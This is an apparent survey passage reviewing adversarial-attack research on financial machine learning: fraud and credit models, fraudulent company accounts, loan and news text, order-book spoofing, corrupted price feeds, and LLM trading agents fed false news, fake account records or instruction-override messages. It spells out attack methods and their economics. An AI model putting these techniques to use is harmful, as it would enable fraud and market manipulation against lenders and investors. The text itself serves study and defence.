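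In *Transferable Adversarial Robustness for Categorical Data via Universal Robust Embeddings* (2023), Kireev, Andriushchenko and colleagues replaced this price for a dataset of fraudulent bank applications. They priced a fake payslip at about $10, whatever income it shows. An applicant who earns $64,000, the median in the Lending Club data, and claims to earn twice as much would pay $64,000 under the earlier price and $10 under the later one. The false claim raises income by slightly more than one standard deviation, ten times what FraudBench allows. A distance limit therefore excludes this attack as too large, although almost anyone could afford it.

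Other prices are rougher still. An applicant can raise a credit score by "piggybacking", which means paying someone with good credit to share an account. The extended paper assumes that each such deal halves the gap between the applicant's score s and a perfect score of 1, so reaching s′ costs

C · log₂((1 − s) / (1 − s′)), with C = $10,000.

One deal raises a score from 0.5 to 0.75, or from 0.9 to 0.95. Kireev and colleagues offer the formula as an illustration because they don't know how the agencies calculate scores.

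The 2023 follow-up also extends the defence to tree models. A neural network learns a numerical code for each category, and adversarial training moves the codes of categories that are cheap to swap closer together. The researchers merge codes that end up close and train ordinary trees on the result, so a cheap swap often leaves the trees' input unchanged. These are LightGBM's accuracies on balanced data, in percent.

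| Dataset and spending limit | Clean, before → after | Attacked, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| IEEE-CIS, $10 | 81.2 → 79.3 | 53.9 → 78.5 |
| Bank applications, $1 | 74.1 → 68.1 | 49.2 → 67.5 |
| Simulated card purchases, $100 | 83.1 → 79.6 | 69.9 → 72.5 |

The defence works very well on IEEE-CIS, where it gains almost 25 points and loses 2. On the simulated purchases, it loses more accuracy than it recovers. In the test of the bank-application model, an applicant with a $1 budget can't afford the $10 payslip, so no one lies about income. The $10 limit on IEEE-CIS also excludes a new card.

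### From a raw purchase to the computed features

FraudBench's mask excludes a thief's indirect influence on computed features. Melo, Bravo and colleagues (2023) at Feedzai, a company that sells fraud detection, had already found a way to include it. In *Adversarial training for tabular data with attack propagation*, they alter the raw purchase and then work out how each computed feature would change.

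Working back from altered features to transactions is much harder. If an attack raises "purchases with this card in the last 24 hours" from 5 to 12, someone has to find seven more purchases, and those purchases also change other features. *Adversarial Learning in Real-World Fraud Detection* (Lunghi, Simitsis and colleagues, 2023) reports that suitable transactions are generally very hard to find and sometimes don't exist.

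Melo and colleagues propagate an attack in four steps:

1. They change fields such as location and network address directly.
2. They shift the time of the purchase, which changes the earlier purchases that fall within each time window, and update the features.
3. They change the amount and update the sums and averages that include it.
4. If the thief switches to another card, they reset the card's history, so that its count of recent purchases returns to 1.

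In their example of the third step, purchases on a card total 1,200 over the last hour, including 100 for the current purchase. Cutting the current purchase to 50 lowers the hourly total to 1,150. If the hour contained six purchases, the average would fall from 200 to about 192, and the ratio of the current amount to that average would fall from 0.50 to 0.26. The thief's single change would therefore alter at least four of the model's inputs, namely the amount, the total, the average and the ratio.

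Sums are easy to update exactly, but recomputing features after a time shift takes a lot of computation inside a training loop. For busy merchants, Melo and colleagues looked up each feature's average value at the new hour. For individual cards, they trained models to predict the new values. They dropped the features these models predicted badly, which did not noticeably harm the original detector.

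The experts they interviewed helped them set the costs, which are points on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Change | Cost in points |
|---|---|
| Network address | 3 |
| Location | 4 |
| Time, by up to a week | up to 18 |
| Amount, from 2% to five times the original | up to 26 |
| New card number, other card details unchanged | 33 |
| Entirely different card | 49 |

### What Feedzai's defence gained and lost

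The data came from a payment network and included about 34 million online purchases, 1.2% of them fraudulent. The detector was a LightGBM model with about 250 computed features. Melo and colleagues scored it by the area under the ROC curve up to a false positive rate of 1%, since issuers can't investigate many false alarms. After rescaling, a perfect detector scores 1 and a random one scores 0.005. The original detector scored 0.42.

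For adversarial training, they attacked 5% of the frauds in the training data, updated the model, and repeated this with new attacks on the updated model. Their search never makes a fraud easier to catch, so the defended models can't do better under attack than on clean data, whereas the Twente group's did.

Moderate attacks lowered the original detector's score by about 30%, to roughly 0.29, and the most aggressive ones made it no better than random guessing. Adversarial training prevented most of this damage but lowered the score on ordinary purchases by 4–7%, to about 0.39–0.40. The drop was largest for models trained against the strongest attacks.

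Whether the defence is worthwhile depends on how many thieves attack the model this way. The score is an average over frauds, so even if attacks did not lower the defended model's score any further, a 7% loss from the defence would be justified only if at least about 23% of frauds came from attackers who could cut the undefended model's score by 30%. For a 4% loss, the threshold would be about 13%. The defended model misses more frauds or raises more false alarms every day, a drawback that Lunghi and colleagues warn about in defences against threats that may be rare.

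### Company accounts that must add up

Lenders also rely on the accounts of the companies that borrow from them. A company listed in the United States writes its own annual report, the 10-K, and files it with the Securities and Exchange Commission. *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks on Financial Reporting via Maximum Violated Multi-Objective Attack* (Raff, Kukla and colleagues, 2025) considers a company that wants to overstate its earnings per share while lowering its M-score, a widely used fraud score. The M-score is a weighted sum of eight ratios, and a value above −1.78 suggests manipulation.

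The two aims conflict because the M-score measures the traces that fake profits leave. One term is 0.92 times the ratio of unpaid customer bills to sales, divided by the same ratio for the previous year. Another is 4.679 times the part of profit that did not arrive as cash, divided by total assets.

A hypothetical company has $100 million of sales, $100 million of assets and $10 million of unpaid customer bills. Its profit and operating cash flow are both $5 million, and its other ratios match last year's. Its M-score is −2.48. If it invents $6 million of sales and records them as unpaid bills, its profit rises to $11 million, ignoring tax. Unpaid bills rise from 10% to 15.1% of sales, which adds 0.47 to the score, and the profit not matched by cash adds 0.26. These two changes alone bring the score to about −1.75, which is in the suspicious range.

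Raff and colleagues worked with two accountants and a lawyer to design their attack. They arranged the accounts as a tree, so that changing one item updates every total above it, and listed manipulations that occur in real frauds. A company can invent sales, relabel production costs as administrative costs, miscount its inventory, record maintenance as a purchase of equipment, or swap short-term and long-term debt. The attack can change each item by at most ε, which ranges from 5% to 40% of the item's value.

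To balance its two goals, the attack then measures the change Δ in each on a logarithmic scale, sign(Δ) · ln(|Δ| + 1), so that the goal with the larger numbers doesn't dominate. A softmax function turns the results into weights, giving more to the goal that is doing worse. If the invented company has 10 million shares, its fake sales raise earnings per share by $0.60 and the M-score by 0.73. The weights are then 27% for earnings and 73% for the M-score, so the next step mostly lowers the M-score.

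Raff and colleagues tested the method on reports from 402 companies with confirmed fraud. Success means that earnings rise and the M-score falls.

| Goal of the attack | Limit per item | Success | Average change in M-score | Average change in earnings per share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earnings only | 40% | 8.9% | +93% | +120% |
| M-score only | 40% | 1.8% | −41% | −135% |
| Both, with shifting weights | 5% | 49.1% | −9% | +33% |
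| Both, with shifting weights | 40% | 63.8% | −16% | +58% |

### Reading the 100–200%

According to the abstract, a company could inflate its earnings by 100–200% in about half of cases while lowering its fraud score by 15%. The averages in the table are smaller. The 15% is close to the average reduction at the largest limit, but the 100–200% applies only to a group of especially successful attacks.

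Because earnings can change sign, Raff and colleagues calculate percentages by dividing each change by the average size of the old and new values, so no change can exceed 200%. Tripled earnings count as a 100% rise, and any loss that becomes a profit counts as 200%, even if the company goes from losing one cent per share to making one. A 15% fall in the M-score takes a company from −1.78 to about −2.07. Raff and colleagues count any fall as a success and don't report how many companies crossed the threshold from the suspicious side.

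The accounting rules may have a more serious problem. In the paper's description, each dollar of invented sales adds a dollar of unpaid bills, but the printed formula multiplies each item by its own percentage change. Sales of $100 million would grow by 6% to $106 million, and unpaid bills of $10 million would grow by 6% to $10.6 million. Unpaid bills would stay at 10% of sales, and the strongest warning sign in the example would disappear. If the code follows the formula, some of the altered accounts don't balance and the success rates are too high.

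Raff and colleagues also tried to fool a second fraud score, and with all three goals the attack succeeded in 43–63% of cases. This is weaker confirmation than it seems, because the second score subtracts 33 times the ratio of profit to assets, so inflating profit automatically lowers it.

A harmful change to company accounts need not be small. The company wants everyone who reads the report to notice the higher profit. It needs the fraud score to stay low, however far the new accounts are from the true ones. Raff and colleagues chose 40% as their largest limit because real frauds have changed single items by more than 70%.

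They also state that their attack does not help a company get past its auditors. Young (2026) omits that caveat in *The Future of AI-Enhanced Fraud*, an article for accountants that calls the study a wake-up call. Young also repeats the 100–200% and 15% figures without mentioning that they apply to only about half of cases.

### Who sets the costs

| Study | Unit of the limit | Who set it | Evidence |
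|---|---|---|---|
| Kireev and colleagues, NDSS paper | Dollars | The researchers | Black-market prices for cards and SIM cards, assumptions for most other fields |
| Kireev and colleagues, follow-up | Dollars | The researchers | Prices from online shops and black markets, rough estimates for travel |
| Melo and colleagues | Points out of 100 | The researchers, advised by fraud experts | Interviews |
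| Raff and colleagues | Percentage of each item | The researchers, with accountants and a lawyer | Changes seen in a real fraud |

The dollar prices are the easiest to check and the only ones that show whether an attack would be profitable. They work well for things that criminals openly sell, but poorly for things like a false diploma, which Kireev and colleagues price at $1,000 as an example. Feedzai's experts probably know more about how thieves work, but their points only rank the changes, and Melo and colleagues call the values illustrative. Raff and colleagues only limit the size of each change, so within that limit inventing sales counts the same as relabelling an expense, and the risk of prosecution isn't counted.

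None of the four studies bases its costs on what caught fraudsters had spent or on how far real borrowers misreport. Without such data, a lender can still test how much its results depend on the assumed prices. For example, if a stolen card cost $5 instead of $20, a thief with $10 could afford all three changes on IEEE-CIS. The success rate against the undefended models would rise from 45% to 57%, and a model trained against the old $10 attacker would have had no training on card changes.

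## Small changes of wording in loan descriptions and market news

Text is easy to attack because rewording a sentence is free and requires no forged document. Some lending platforms let borrowers explain in their own words why they want a loan, and some trading programs trade based on tweets and headlines. ε doesn't apply to these inputs because a word can't be changed by a fraction. Researchers instead limit the number of words changed, require the new text to stay close in meaning, or require that readers not notice the change.

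### Counting words, measuring meaning and asking readers

A cap on the number of changed words is easy to enforce but doesn't preserve the meaning. Replacing "never" with "recently" in "I have never missed a payment" changes one word in six, and in a 100-word description the same swap would count as a 1% change.

To measure how similar an altered text is in meaning to the original, researchers usually pass both through an encoder, a model that turns a text into a list of numbers, and calculate the cosine similarity of the two lists. Encoders learn from the contexts in which words appear, so opposites such as "rose" and "fell" can get similar numbers. *LBA* (2026), an attack designed to use few queries, combines cosine similarity with three other automated measures: the share of words changed, the increase in grammatical errors and the text's predictability according to GPT-2, an older language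 model. It also uses GPT-4o to check whether the altered text still fits its original label.

Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, surveyed 378 people about reviews of films and services, some of them altered by nine standard word-swapping attacks. Readers disagreed with the original label, positive or negative, for 28% of the altered reviews and 11% of the unaltered ones, so the edits account for about 17 percentage points. They recognised 60% of the altered reviews as the work of a computer.

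Readers chose the right label 86% of the time with TextFooler, which swaps in synonyms, but only 55% of the time, close to guessing, with BAE and CLARE, which use a language model to propose words that fit the sentence. Automatic scores can miss such failures. In *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (2025), human judges found that only 7% of a sample of altered texts kept their meaning, while 63% changed it and 30% made no sense. The automatic evaluation had given very different results.

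### Loan descriptions

*Credit Risk Meets Large Language Models* (2024) describes a method in which BERT, a language model, reads a borrower's loan description and produces a risk score that is added to the credit model's inputs. Schwab and Kriebel (2026), in *Mitigating adversarial attacks on transformer models in credit scoring*, tested the stability of such models on data from peer-to-peer lending, in which individuals fund one another's loans. They found that small changes to the descriptions, which they call semantically neutral, could substantially alter the models' outputs and lead to mispriced loans.

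On the $12,000 loan from the earlier expected-loss example, a rewording that lowered the predicted default probability from 20% to 15% would reduce the estimated loss by $360, or 3% of the loan. A lender that used this estimate to set its price would undercharge by about that much. Wording can also raise the estimate, even without an attacker, so an honest borrower who happens to choose an unlucky phrase could pay more than an otherwise identical borrower who chose another.

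Of the two defences Schwab and Kriebel tried, adversarial training made the models more robust without reducing their predictive performance. Feedzai's fraud detector, by contrast, became slightly worse on ordinary purchases, possibly because the amount and location of a purchase are evidence of fraud, whereas a choice between synonyms carries little information about default and a model loses little by ignoring it. As in the Twente study, the gain in robustness is convincing only if the attacks targeted the defended model itself.

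The other defence, topic modelling, replaces the text with a summary of its themes, such as medical bills or home repairs. Schwab and Kriebel found this representation more stable and easier to interpret. Swapping a word for its synonym should barely change the themes, although a borrower could still invent a more respectable purpose for the loan. In their economic analysis, robust models reduced mispricing and improved outcomes for all parties. This can hold for lenders and borrowers as groups, but not for a borrower who had received an undeserved discount because of how they worded their description.

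A loan officer would probably not catch a neutral edit, because the officer sees only the version the borrower submits and the edit adds nothing false. "I want to combine my card debts" and "I want to consolidate my card balances" mean the same thing, so no payslip or bank statement could show that only one is true. An officer could catch an edit that looks neutral but changes a factual claim. For example, a synonym program might replace "steady job" with "permanent job", which is a claim about the borrower's contract, and the lender can ask to see that contract.

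### One word in one tweet

In *A Word is Worth A Thousand Dollars*, an early study of this kind in trading, Xie, Wang and colleagues (2022) attacked three neural networks that use tweets and past prices to predict whether a stock will rise or fall the next day. The data covered 88 stocks from 2014 to 2016. The attacker can't edit other people's tweets, so they copy a relevant tweet, replace one word and post the result as a quote tweet.

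Xie and colleagues chose the tweet, the word and the replacement by treating each yes-or-no choice as a number between 0 and 1, adjusting those numbers with the model's gradient, and keeping the choices with the highest values. The attack is white-box because it needs the model's gradient. They also tried a greedy search that alternates between the choices, and a random version as a control. The table shows the percentage of correct predictions that each attack reversed.

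| Model | Random | Gradient | Greedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stocknet | 4.5 | 16.8 | 11.8 |
| FinGRU | 5.1 | 16.4 | 14.1 |
| FinLSTM | 11.9 | 16.5 | 19.7 |

On FinLSTM, the random control did most of the damage that the gradient attack did, so much of the damage comes from adding almost any altered tweet. Allowing more words and tweets helped the attack only slightly.

In a trading simulation with $10,000, the attack on Stocknet cost the investor an extra $3,200 over about two years. Xie and colleagues write the difference as 75% minus 43%. If these percentages are the shares of the $10,000 left at the end, the investor lost a quarter of the money even without an attack.

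The main test also gives the attacker hindsight, because Xie and colleagues attacked only predictions that turned out to be correct, which nobody can know until the next day. They put the best accuracy in this field at about 60%. At that rate, an attacker who reversed 100 predictions without hindsight would make 60 correct ones wrong and 40 wrong ones correct, for a net loss of 20 correct predictions instead of 100. If the trading simulation selected predictions the same way, it greatly overstates the financial loss.

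The paper's own example also undermines the claim that the altered tweets keep their meaning. The mining company BHP had announced a demerger, with details "expected to be filled in on Tuesday". The attack changed "filled" to "exercised", which makes the phrase ungrammatical and would probably make a human reader stumble. The attack measured similarity using GloVe, a set of numerical codes for words. A quote tweet also displays the original, so the reader could compare the two.

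Newer attacks produce more natural sentences. Leippold and Turetken (2024), in *Battle of Transformers*, had GPT-4o reword financial text, using a similarity score to keep it close to the original. An example in tommijohnsen's *How to Break a Financial Sentiment Model Without Changing What It Means* replaces "rose 10 percent to EUR 566 million" with "increased to EUR 566 million". This edit preserves the meaning because both versions give the earlier profit of EUR 515 million, so a reader can still work out the 10%. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Semantics-Preserving Adversarial Attacks on Event-Driven Stock Prediction Models*, report a 93.4% success rate with fluent rewritten text against financial language models such as FinBERT. A wrong sentiment label costs an investor money only if it leads to a worse trade, which has to be tested separately.

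### Headlines that look unchanged

Rizvani, Apruzzese and Laskov (2026) ran such a test in *Adversarial News and Lost Profits*. Their trading program combines a price forecast with FinBERT's sentiment scores for headlines. It traded ten large American stocks with a simulated $1 million from February 2024 to April 2025 and earned 19.22%, compared with 7.9% for a version that did not use the news.

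Rizvani and colleagues studied an attacker who may alter the headlines about one stock on one day, without any visible change. One method replaces letters in the company's name with Cyrillic ones that look the same, so the program can't match the headline to a stock. The other adds the words "losses and layoffs" in web code that a browser doesn't display. They simulated each combination of stock and day separately.

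| | Cyrillic letters | Hidden text |
|---|---|---|
| Headlines misread | 99.1% | 65.6% |
| Average change in 14-month return | −3.67 points | −3.18 points |
| Worst case | −17.7 points | −17.7 points |

The reported average losses are implausibly large. All the news about all ten stocks over 14 months added 11.3 points to the return. There were about 4,200 combinations of stock and day, so losing the news for one of them should lower the return by about 0.003 points on average, or about 0.01 if only a quarter of them had any news. But the reported average loss for the Cyrillic attack is about a third of the full 11.3 points.

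Rizvani and colleagues explain that one changed trade alters the cash available for later trades, which affects the rest of the run. This can explain large changes in return, but not why they are nearly always losses. A likelier explanation is that the unattacked run was lucky, so almost any disturbance would have lowered its return. Deleting one random headline or delaying one random trade by a day would test this. If the return still fell by three or four points, the loss would have little to do with the attack.

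They repeated the experiment with nine other language models, and o3, a reasoning model from OpenAI, was the most robust to the Cyrillic letters, with an average change in return of 0.5 points. For all nine, the share of days on which the attack affected the system equals, to within rounding, the drop in the model's accuracy at matching headlines to stocks (44.5% and 44.50 points for GPT-5). The two should differ, because several headlines can appear on the same day and missing one doesn't always change a trade. The system-level results may therefore come from the accuracy figures and not from separate simulations.

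These edits are invisible, but the hidden text adds a false claim about the company. A second news source would normally contradict it. In the experiment, though, the attacker alters every headline about the chosen stock that day, including nine about Nvidia on 1 August 2024. Someone who intercepted the whole news feed could do that, but a rogue editor at one outlet could do it only if all the headlines came from that outlet. Rizvani and colleagues also wrote a filter that converts the Cyrillic letters back. It stopped that attack every time, although other lookalike characters would need their own rules.

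The simulated losses also depend on whether news helps the trading program at all. *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (2026) gave language-model traders the headlines of a different company on every decision day. Their total return changed by −2.2 points, with an interval from −5.3 to +1.1, which shows no clear harm from consistently wrong news. The agents cited news as a reason for 29% of their ordinary decisions, but its content did not measurably improve those decisions.

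### The same claim with and without a source

An attacker who can post messages but can't alter real headlines can still post a false one. Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Fake News, Real Crashes*, added one short false item to the news read by a trading agent based on GPT-4o-mini. Across 15 American stocks, false information changed 62% of decisions, compared with 14% for messages that tried to override the agent's instructions. Two items, including a report that the chief executive had been arrested, changed the decision on every stock in every run. As a control, they repeated the decisions 150 times without an attack, and none changed.

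Wang and Saxena then varied the wording of the arrest report. Removing either the source ("federal investigators") or the urgency ("BREAKING") reduced its success from 100% to 0%. This test used one stock and five repetitions per wording, so it doesn't establish a general rate. They describe the claim as unchanged, but only removing "BREAKING" leaves the evidence for it nearly the same. A named source is evidence, and a careful human trader would also give less weight to an arrest report without one. The agent's mistake is to accept the named source even though anyone could have typed that name.

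On the five strongest attacks, the newer GPT-5 changed its decision about as often as GPT-4o, 45% of the time compared with 44%. Changed decisions did not always lose money. In a two-month simulation with $10,000 of equity and $10,000 of borrowing, a single false news item left the victim better off on average, by $30 if the news was good and $125 if it was bad. Daily false reports of an arrest cost the victim an average of $309, while daily false good news brought an average gain of $1,309, mostly because one stock rose sharply.

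### What a second source would catch

Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, replayed real hoaxes to three newer models. One was a 2013 tweet that hackers posted from the Associated Press account, reporting explosions at the White House and an injury to Barack Obama. With his name in the text, Gemini 3.5 Flash sold in 28% of cases, and most of its other replies mentioned the hack or called the item a hoax. When "the President" replaced the name, it sold in 96%. The edit changes the meaning now that Obama is no longer president, though it would not have in 2013. Still, the jump suggests that the model had recognised a famous tweet instead of judging the claim.

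GPT-5.6 Luna was more cautious. It held its shares in 318 of 324 decisions on the tweet and on a false report of an explosion at the Pentagon, and in 307 of them it wrote that the news needed confirmation. But all three models sold all their shares every time in response to a fake company press release, which was modelled on one that briefly cut the value of Emulex, a technology company, by $2.2 billion in 2000.

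Wang and Saxena also simulated a market with 400 such agents. A false headline lowered the price by about 9.6% at worst, but by only 0.1% if the agents had to wait for a second source. The rule works perfectly in the simulation because no second source ever repeats the false headline. When the check failed for half the agents, the price still crashed in 88% of runs. Real outlets copy one another, so a second report may not be independent. Checking the name of the source would probably not have stopped the real hoaxes either, since they came through a hacked news account, fake verified accounts and a press-release wire.

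## Trading models given perturbed prices and order books

Trading programs also use numbers, mainly recent prices and the order book, which lists offers to buy a stock (bids) and sell it (asks) that have not yet been accepted. If the highest bid is $9.00 and the lowest ask is $9.01, a trader who wants shares immediately pays $9.01. A trader who can wait may instead add a bid at $9.00 or lower, which stays in the book until someone trades against it or the trader cancels it. A trading classifier uses this data to predict whether the price will rise or fall over the next few seconds or minutes.

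A credit applicant can enter a false number on a form, but an attacker who wants to change market data must either place real orders or tamper with the data on its way from the exchange to the victim. Placing orders ties up capital and may lead to unwanted trades.

### Orders added to the book

*Adversarial Attacks on Machine Learning Systems for High-Frequency Trading* (Goldblum, Schwarzschild et al., 2020) uses Nasdaq order books for Ford, General Electric and Nvidia from September and October 2019. It reduces each snapshot of the book to the average of the ten best bid and ten best ask prices, weighted by the number of shares at each price. The models take 60 seconds of this average, sampled 100 times a second, and predict whether it will be higher, lower or about the same ten seconds later.

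The attacker can add whole numbers of shares at those twenty prices. Suppose a smaller book has 10,000 shares at each of $8.99, $9.00, $9.01 and $9.02, for an average of $9.005. A fake ask for 1,000 shares at $9.02 raises the average to about $9.0054, although a human trader would take the extra supply as a sign that the price may fall. Some of the weakness that Goldblum and colleagues found may therefore come from this unusual input rather than from order-book models in general.

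Their simulator adds each fake order to every later snapshot until the historical record shows a trade at that price, and then treats the order as filled. The attack follows the model's gradient through this simulator, rounds the orders to whole shares, and stops when the prediction changes or the orders are worth $100,000. As a control, they placed random orders worth more than $2 million.

| Stock and model | Clean accuracy | Random orders | Attack | Average capital | Share of the book |
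|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ford, linear | 34.7% | 34.4% | 16.7% | $26,808 | 0.4% |
| Ford, neural network | 36.6% | 33.1% | 7.2% | $24,055 | 0.4% |
| Ford, LSTM | 36.4% | 35.5% | 21.8% | $10,340 | under 0.1% |
| General Electric, neural network | 36.9% | 33.7% | 9.9% | $23,853 | 0.4% |
| Nvidia, neural network | 35.7% | 34.4% | 27.6% | $49,556 | 2.4% |

An LSTM is a network that processes a sequence one step at a time. Ford traded at about $9 a share, and the average attack on the Ford network needed orders for roughly 2,700 shares. Nvidia was harder to attack because it cost about $180 a share and traded about a fifth as much, so each additional share was a coarser change.

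### Accuracy that starts near chance

With three equally common outcomes, guessing is right 33.3% of the time. Goldblum and colleagues note that even profitable models usually beat such baselines by only a few percentage points. Their models' low accuracy on unperturbed data is therefore not a fault in itself, but it makes the results easy to misread.

Random orders lowered the Ford network's accuracy from 36.6% to 33.1%, which is chance level, and removed about nine-tenths of the General Electric network's advantage over guessing. The paper concludes that the models are robust to noise because accuracy barely fell, but accuracy could hardly have fallen further, however many predictions the noise changed. The optimised attack still used about a hundredth as much capital as the random orders.

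The drop to 7.2% depends on hindsight because the attack, like the one on tweets by Xie and colleagues, changes only predictions that turn out to be correct. On Ford, it overturned about 80% of the network's correct predictions. If it instead changed 80% of all predictions, sending each to one of the other two classes at random, many wrong ones would become right, and accuracy would fall by four points, to about 33%, rather than by 29. An attacker who wants to profit needs to force a particular prediction at a particular time, and has little use for lower overall accuracy.

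### One sequence of orders for any minute

Goldblum and colleagues acknowledge that their basic attack requires knowing the future and the victim's model, so they also built universal perturbations. Each is a single sequence of orders computed from past data and replayed in later minutes. To build one, they took batches of 50 past minutes, calculated how the orders should change to push the model's output for each minute towards a chosen prediction, and added the average change to the sequence. They used a penalty to keep the orders small.

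The table shows how often two such sequences made the model predict the attacker's target class for Ford. The rates include only minutes that the model had classified correctly and whose true class was not the target.

| Model attacked | Sequence built on the linear model | Sequence built on the neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 9.5% | 11.9% |
| Neural network | 23.8% | 36.1% |
| LSTM | 31.2% | 40.5% |

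The adversarial orders made up about 1% of the order book. The LSTM resisted the direct attack best, but it was the easiest to fool with orders designed for another model. Its gradients probably give an attacker poor directions, so the direct test overstated its robustness.

These rates are better evidence of a practical threat than the drop in accuracy, because the attacker doesn't need to know the future. But the substitute and the target were trained on the same stock and the same kind of input. The paper also gives no success rate for a random sequence of the same size, which matters for models that lose their predictive skill when noise is added.

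### The attacker's sums

Suppose an attacker owns 5,000 shares of a stock with a best bid of $9.00 and a best ask of $9.01. Selling immediately would bring $9.00 a share. The attacker instead offers the shares at $9.01 and places fake bids for 10,000 shares at $8.98, hoping that the victim's model will predict a price rise. If the victim buys all 5,000 shares, the attacker earns an extra $50 and cancels the bids.

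The fake bids tie up $89,800 but cost nothing if nobody fills them. If a large seller pushes the price down first, the attacker ends up with 10,000 unwanted shares. Selling those at $8.96 loses $200. With a success rate s and a probability q that someone fills the bids,

expected gain = $50 × s − $200 × q.

At the 36% success rate above, the first term is $18 and the attack breaks even at a fill risk of 9%. At a 12% success rate, roughly the best against the linear model, it breaks even at 3%. The gain also shrinks if other sellers are ahead in the queue at $9.01, since exchanges usually fill orders at the same price in order of arrival. If half the victim's purchase goes to those sellers, the attacker gains $25 instead of $50.

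Moving the fake bids up to $9.00 might influence the model more, but would make them much more likely to be filled. Fabre and Challet (2025), in *Learning the Spoofability of Limit Order Books With Interpretable Probabilistic Neural Networks*, explain that any program looking for a good price on a large trade might accept a big order at the best price. Manipulators therefore place fake orders deeper in the book, at a distance that balances influence against the risk of a fill. Goldblum and colleagues' gradient attack produced a similar pattern without being programmed to, concentrating its orders at the outer edges of the visible book.

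Goldblum and colleagues put the average cost of an attack below $1, excluding fees. Their simulation disadvantages the attacker by filling an entire fake order after a single recorded trade at its price, regardless of the queue. But it also helps the attacker, because the recorded traders can't react to the new orders. The paper doesn't calculate what the attacker would earn from the victim's mistake, so it doesn't establish that the attack is profitable.

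### Prices altered on the way to the trader

*Taking Over the Stock Market* (Nehemya, Mathov and colleagues, 2020) assumes that the attacker controls the price data a broker sends to its customers. The attacker might be the broker, someone who has hacked the broker, or someone who intercepts one customer's connection. The attacker doesn't need to place fake orders, so there is no risk that one will be filled.

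Researchers trained three neural networks on minute-by-minute data for large American stocks. Each network takes 25 minutes of prices, condensed into 17 features, and predicts whether the price will rise or fall over the next five minutes. The researchers used 120 samples from three days in January 2018 to compute a fixed pattern of small price changes that pushes predictions towards "rise". They made a separate pattern for each stock and model, so each pattern is reused over time but only on one stock.

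The changes averaged about 0.02% of the price, or 3.6 cents on a $141 stock. Over the following six weeks, the networks predicted a rise for more than 92% of the altered samples on average. The rate declined gradually and was lowest in the fifth week, when the market fell sharply. Patterns made for one network worked on the other two 93–95% of the time for IBM and Apple, but all three shared training data and the code that computes the features.

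About half the samples would have produced a "rise" prediction without the pattern. The paper also reports a second measure, which is 40–44% for the pattern and 16–18% for random noise of the same tiny size. Nehemya and colleagues define it as the share of samples misclassified, but the networks misclassify about a third of clean samples, so it must be the share of predictions that changed. Random noise therefore changed about one prediction in six, which suggests that many predictions were already close to the cut-off.

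A change of 0.02% is small compared with the price but not with the price movements the networks use. A stock that typically moves 1% in a 390-minute trading day moves about 1%/√390, or 0.05%, in a minute, so the perturbation is about two-fifths of a typical one-minute move. On a $9 stock such as Ford, it would be less than a fifth of a cent, and a price with fractions of a cent could look suspicious.

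The clean accuracy of 66–68% is also surprisingly high for large, heavily traded stocks, possibly because of how the researchers averaged prices. Their features compare one five-minute average with the next. If the outcome does too, the last few prices partly indicate it, because a price that has just risen ends the period above its average, so the next average will probably be higher too. The trend over the last five minutes would then predict the outcome about 68% of the time even for a price that moves at random. The paper doesn't define the outcome precisely enough to settle this, but its published code should. If the explanation is right, the attack mainly disrupts an arithmetical link between overlapping information rather than a forecast that could make money.

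The tests also align each pattern with the start of a 25-minute sample. If a program made a new prediction every minute, the pattern would shift by a minute each time, and the paper doesn't report how well a shifted pattern works.

### Defences against a corrupted feed

Nehemya and colleagues tried adversarial training as a defence. When altered samples made up 40% of the retraining data, the share of altered samples predicted to rise fell from over 90% to about 70%, but accuracy on clean data fell from almost 70% to just under 60%. Relative to the 50% expected from guessing, adversarial training roughly halved both the attacker's influence and the model's skill.

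Comparing prices from several brokers would be a more direct defence, but the researchers warn that additional feeds cost money and that untampered feeds can differ because of timing and errors. Either could easily explain a difference of 0.02%, so the comparison would work better over many minutes than for a single price.

Luszczynski (2025), in *Targeted Manipulation*, used daily rather than minute-by-minute prices. The attack targets N-HiTS, a neural network that uses 100 days of prices to forecast the next 20. It tilts the forecast upwards by changing each day's price by up to 2% of the stock's median price, then recomputes the moving averages and other features from the altered prices. One version doubled the average slope between the first and last forecast prices, from 3.4 to 6.8 cents a day, while the average forecast error rose only from $2.15 to $2.26. Someone who monitored only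 the size of the errors could miss such an attack.

A 2% change is large for daily data. Luszczynski gives the standard deviation of daily returns for only one stock, and it is 1.6%. At a budget of 0.5%, the slope rose by about 30%. The attack also needs the model's gradients, which Luszczynski proposes to obtain with malware that rewrites the forecasting software on the victim's computer. An attacker with that much access could replace the forecast directly, without an adversarial example.

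### Newer targets and larger changes

Recent studies often attack language-model agents, which gather data, decide what to trade and place orders. In *TradeTrap* (Yan, Mei and colleagues, 2025), a compromised data service reported to an agent that Microsoft and Apple had fallen by about 60%. The agent spent 78% of its cash on the two stocks, sold everything when the reported prices recovered the next day, and then acted as if it still held the Apple shares. A check against the previous day's prices would have flagged the false data, so the experiment gives little information about small perturbations.

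False account records did more damage than false news in the same study. One agent received reports that it still held shares it had already sold, so it kept selling, built up a large bet against a rising stock, and lost 61% in a month. Another agent received false reports that it held none of a stock, so it kept buying and earned 9.8% instead of 7.8%, which shows how a rising market can hide a serious failure. These results come from a single October, with $5,000 and no trading fees.

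A model can also appear robust because it hardly trades. In *TraderBench* (2026), seven of twelve language models scored between 32 and 34 on cryptocurrency trading whether or not the researchers had altered the market data, probably because they made few trades. The other five, which traded actively, scored between 45 and 52. *TraderBench* concludes that no model combined a high score with little damage from the altered data, but it reports large variation for only two of the five active models. The other three scored about 47, which seems to contradict the conclusion.

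Other researchers let an adversary change market conditions during training instead of perturbing the model's inputs. In *Bayesian Robust Financial Trading with Adversarial Synthetic Market Data* (2026), for example, the adversary alters macroeconomic conditions. *Adversarial Training for Deep Hedging in Nonstationary Markets* (2026) tests models that offset the risk of an option, using simulated prices fitted to five real stocks. Combining two kinds of adversarial training gave lower risk than either kind alone in all ten comparisons, but the size of the gains varied by stock. Adversarial training may be more useful here than in Nehemya and colleagues' study because a hedging model doesn't have to predict the direction of the next price from a faint signal.

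### Markets that react

A backtest replays historical data, so the attacker's orders and the victim's trades don't change the recorded prices. In a real market, both would move the price, and other traders would respond. Wang and Saxena note that their backtest of agents that receive false news has this limit, so it can't estimate how far the agents' orders would move the market.

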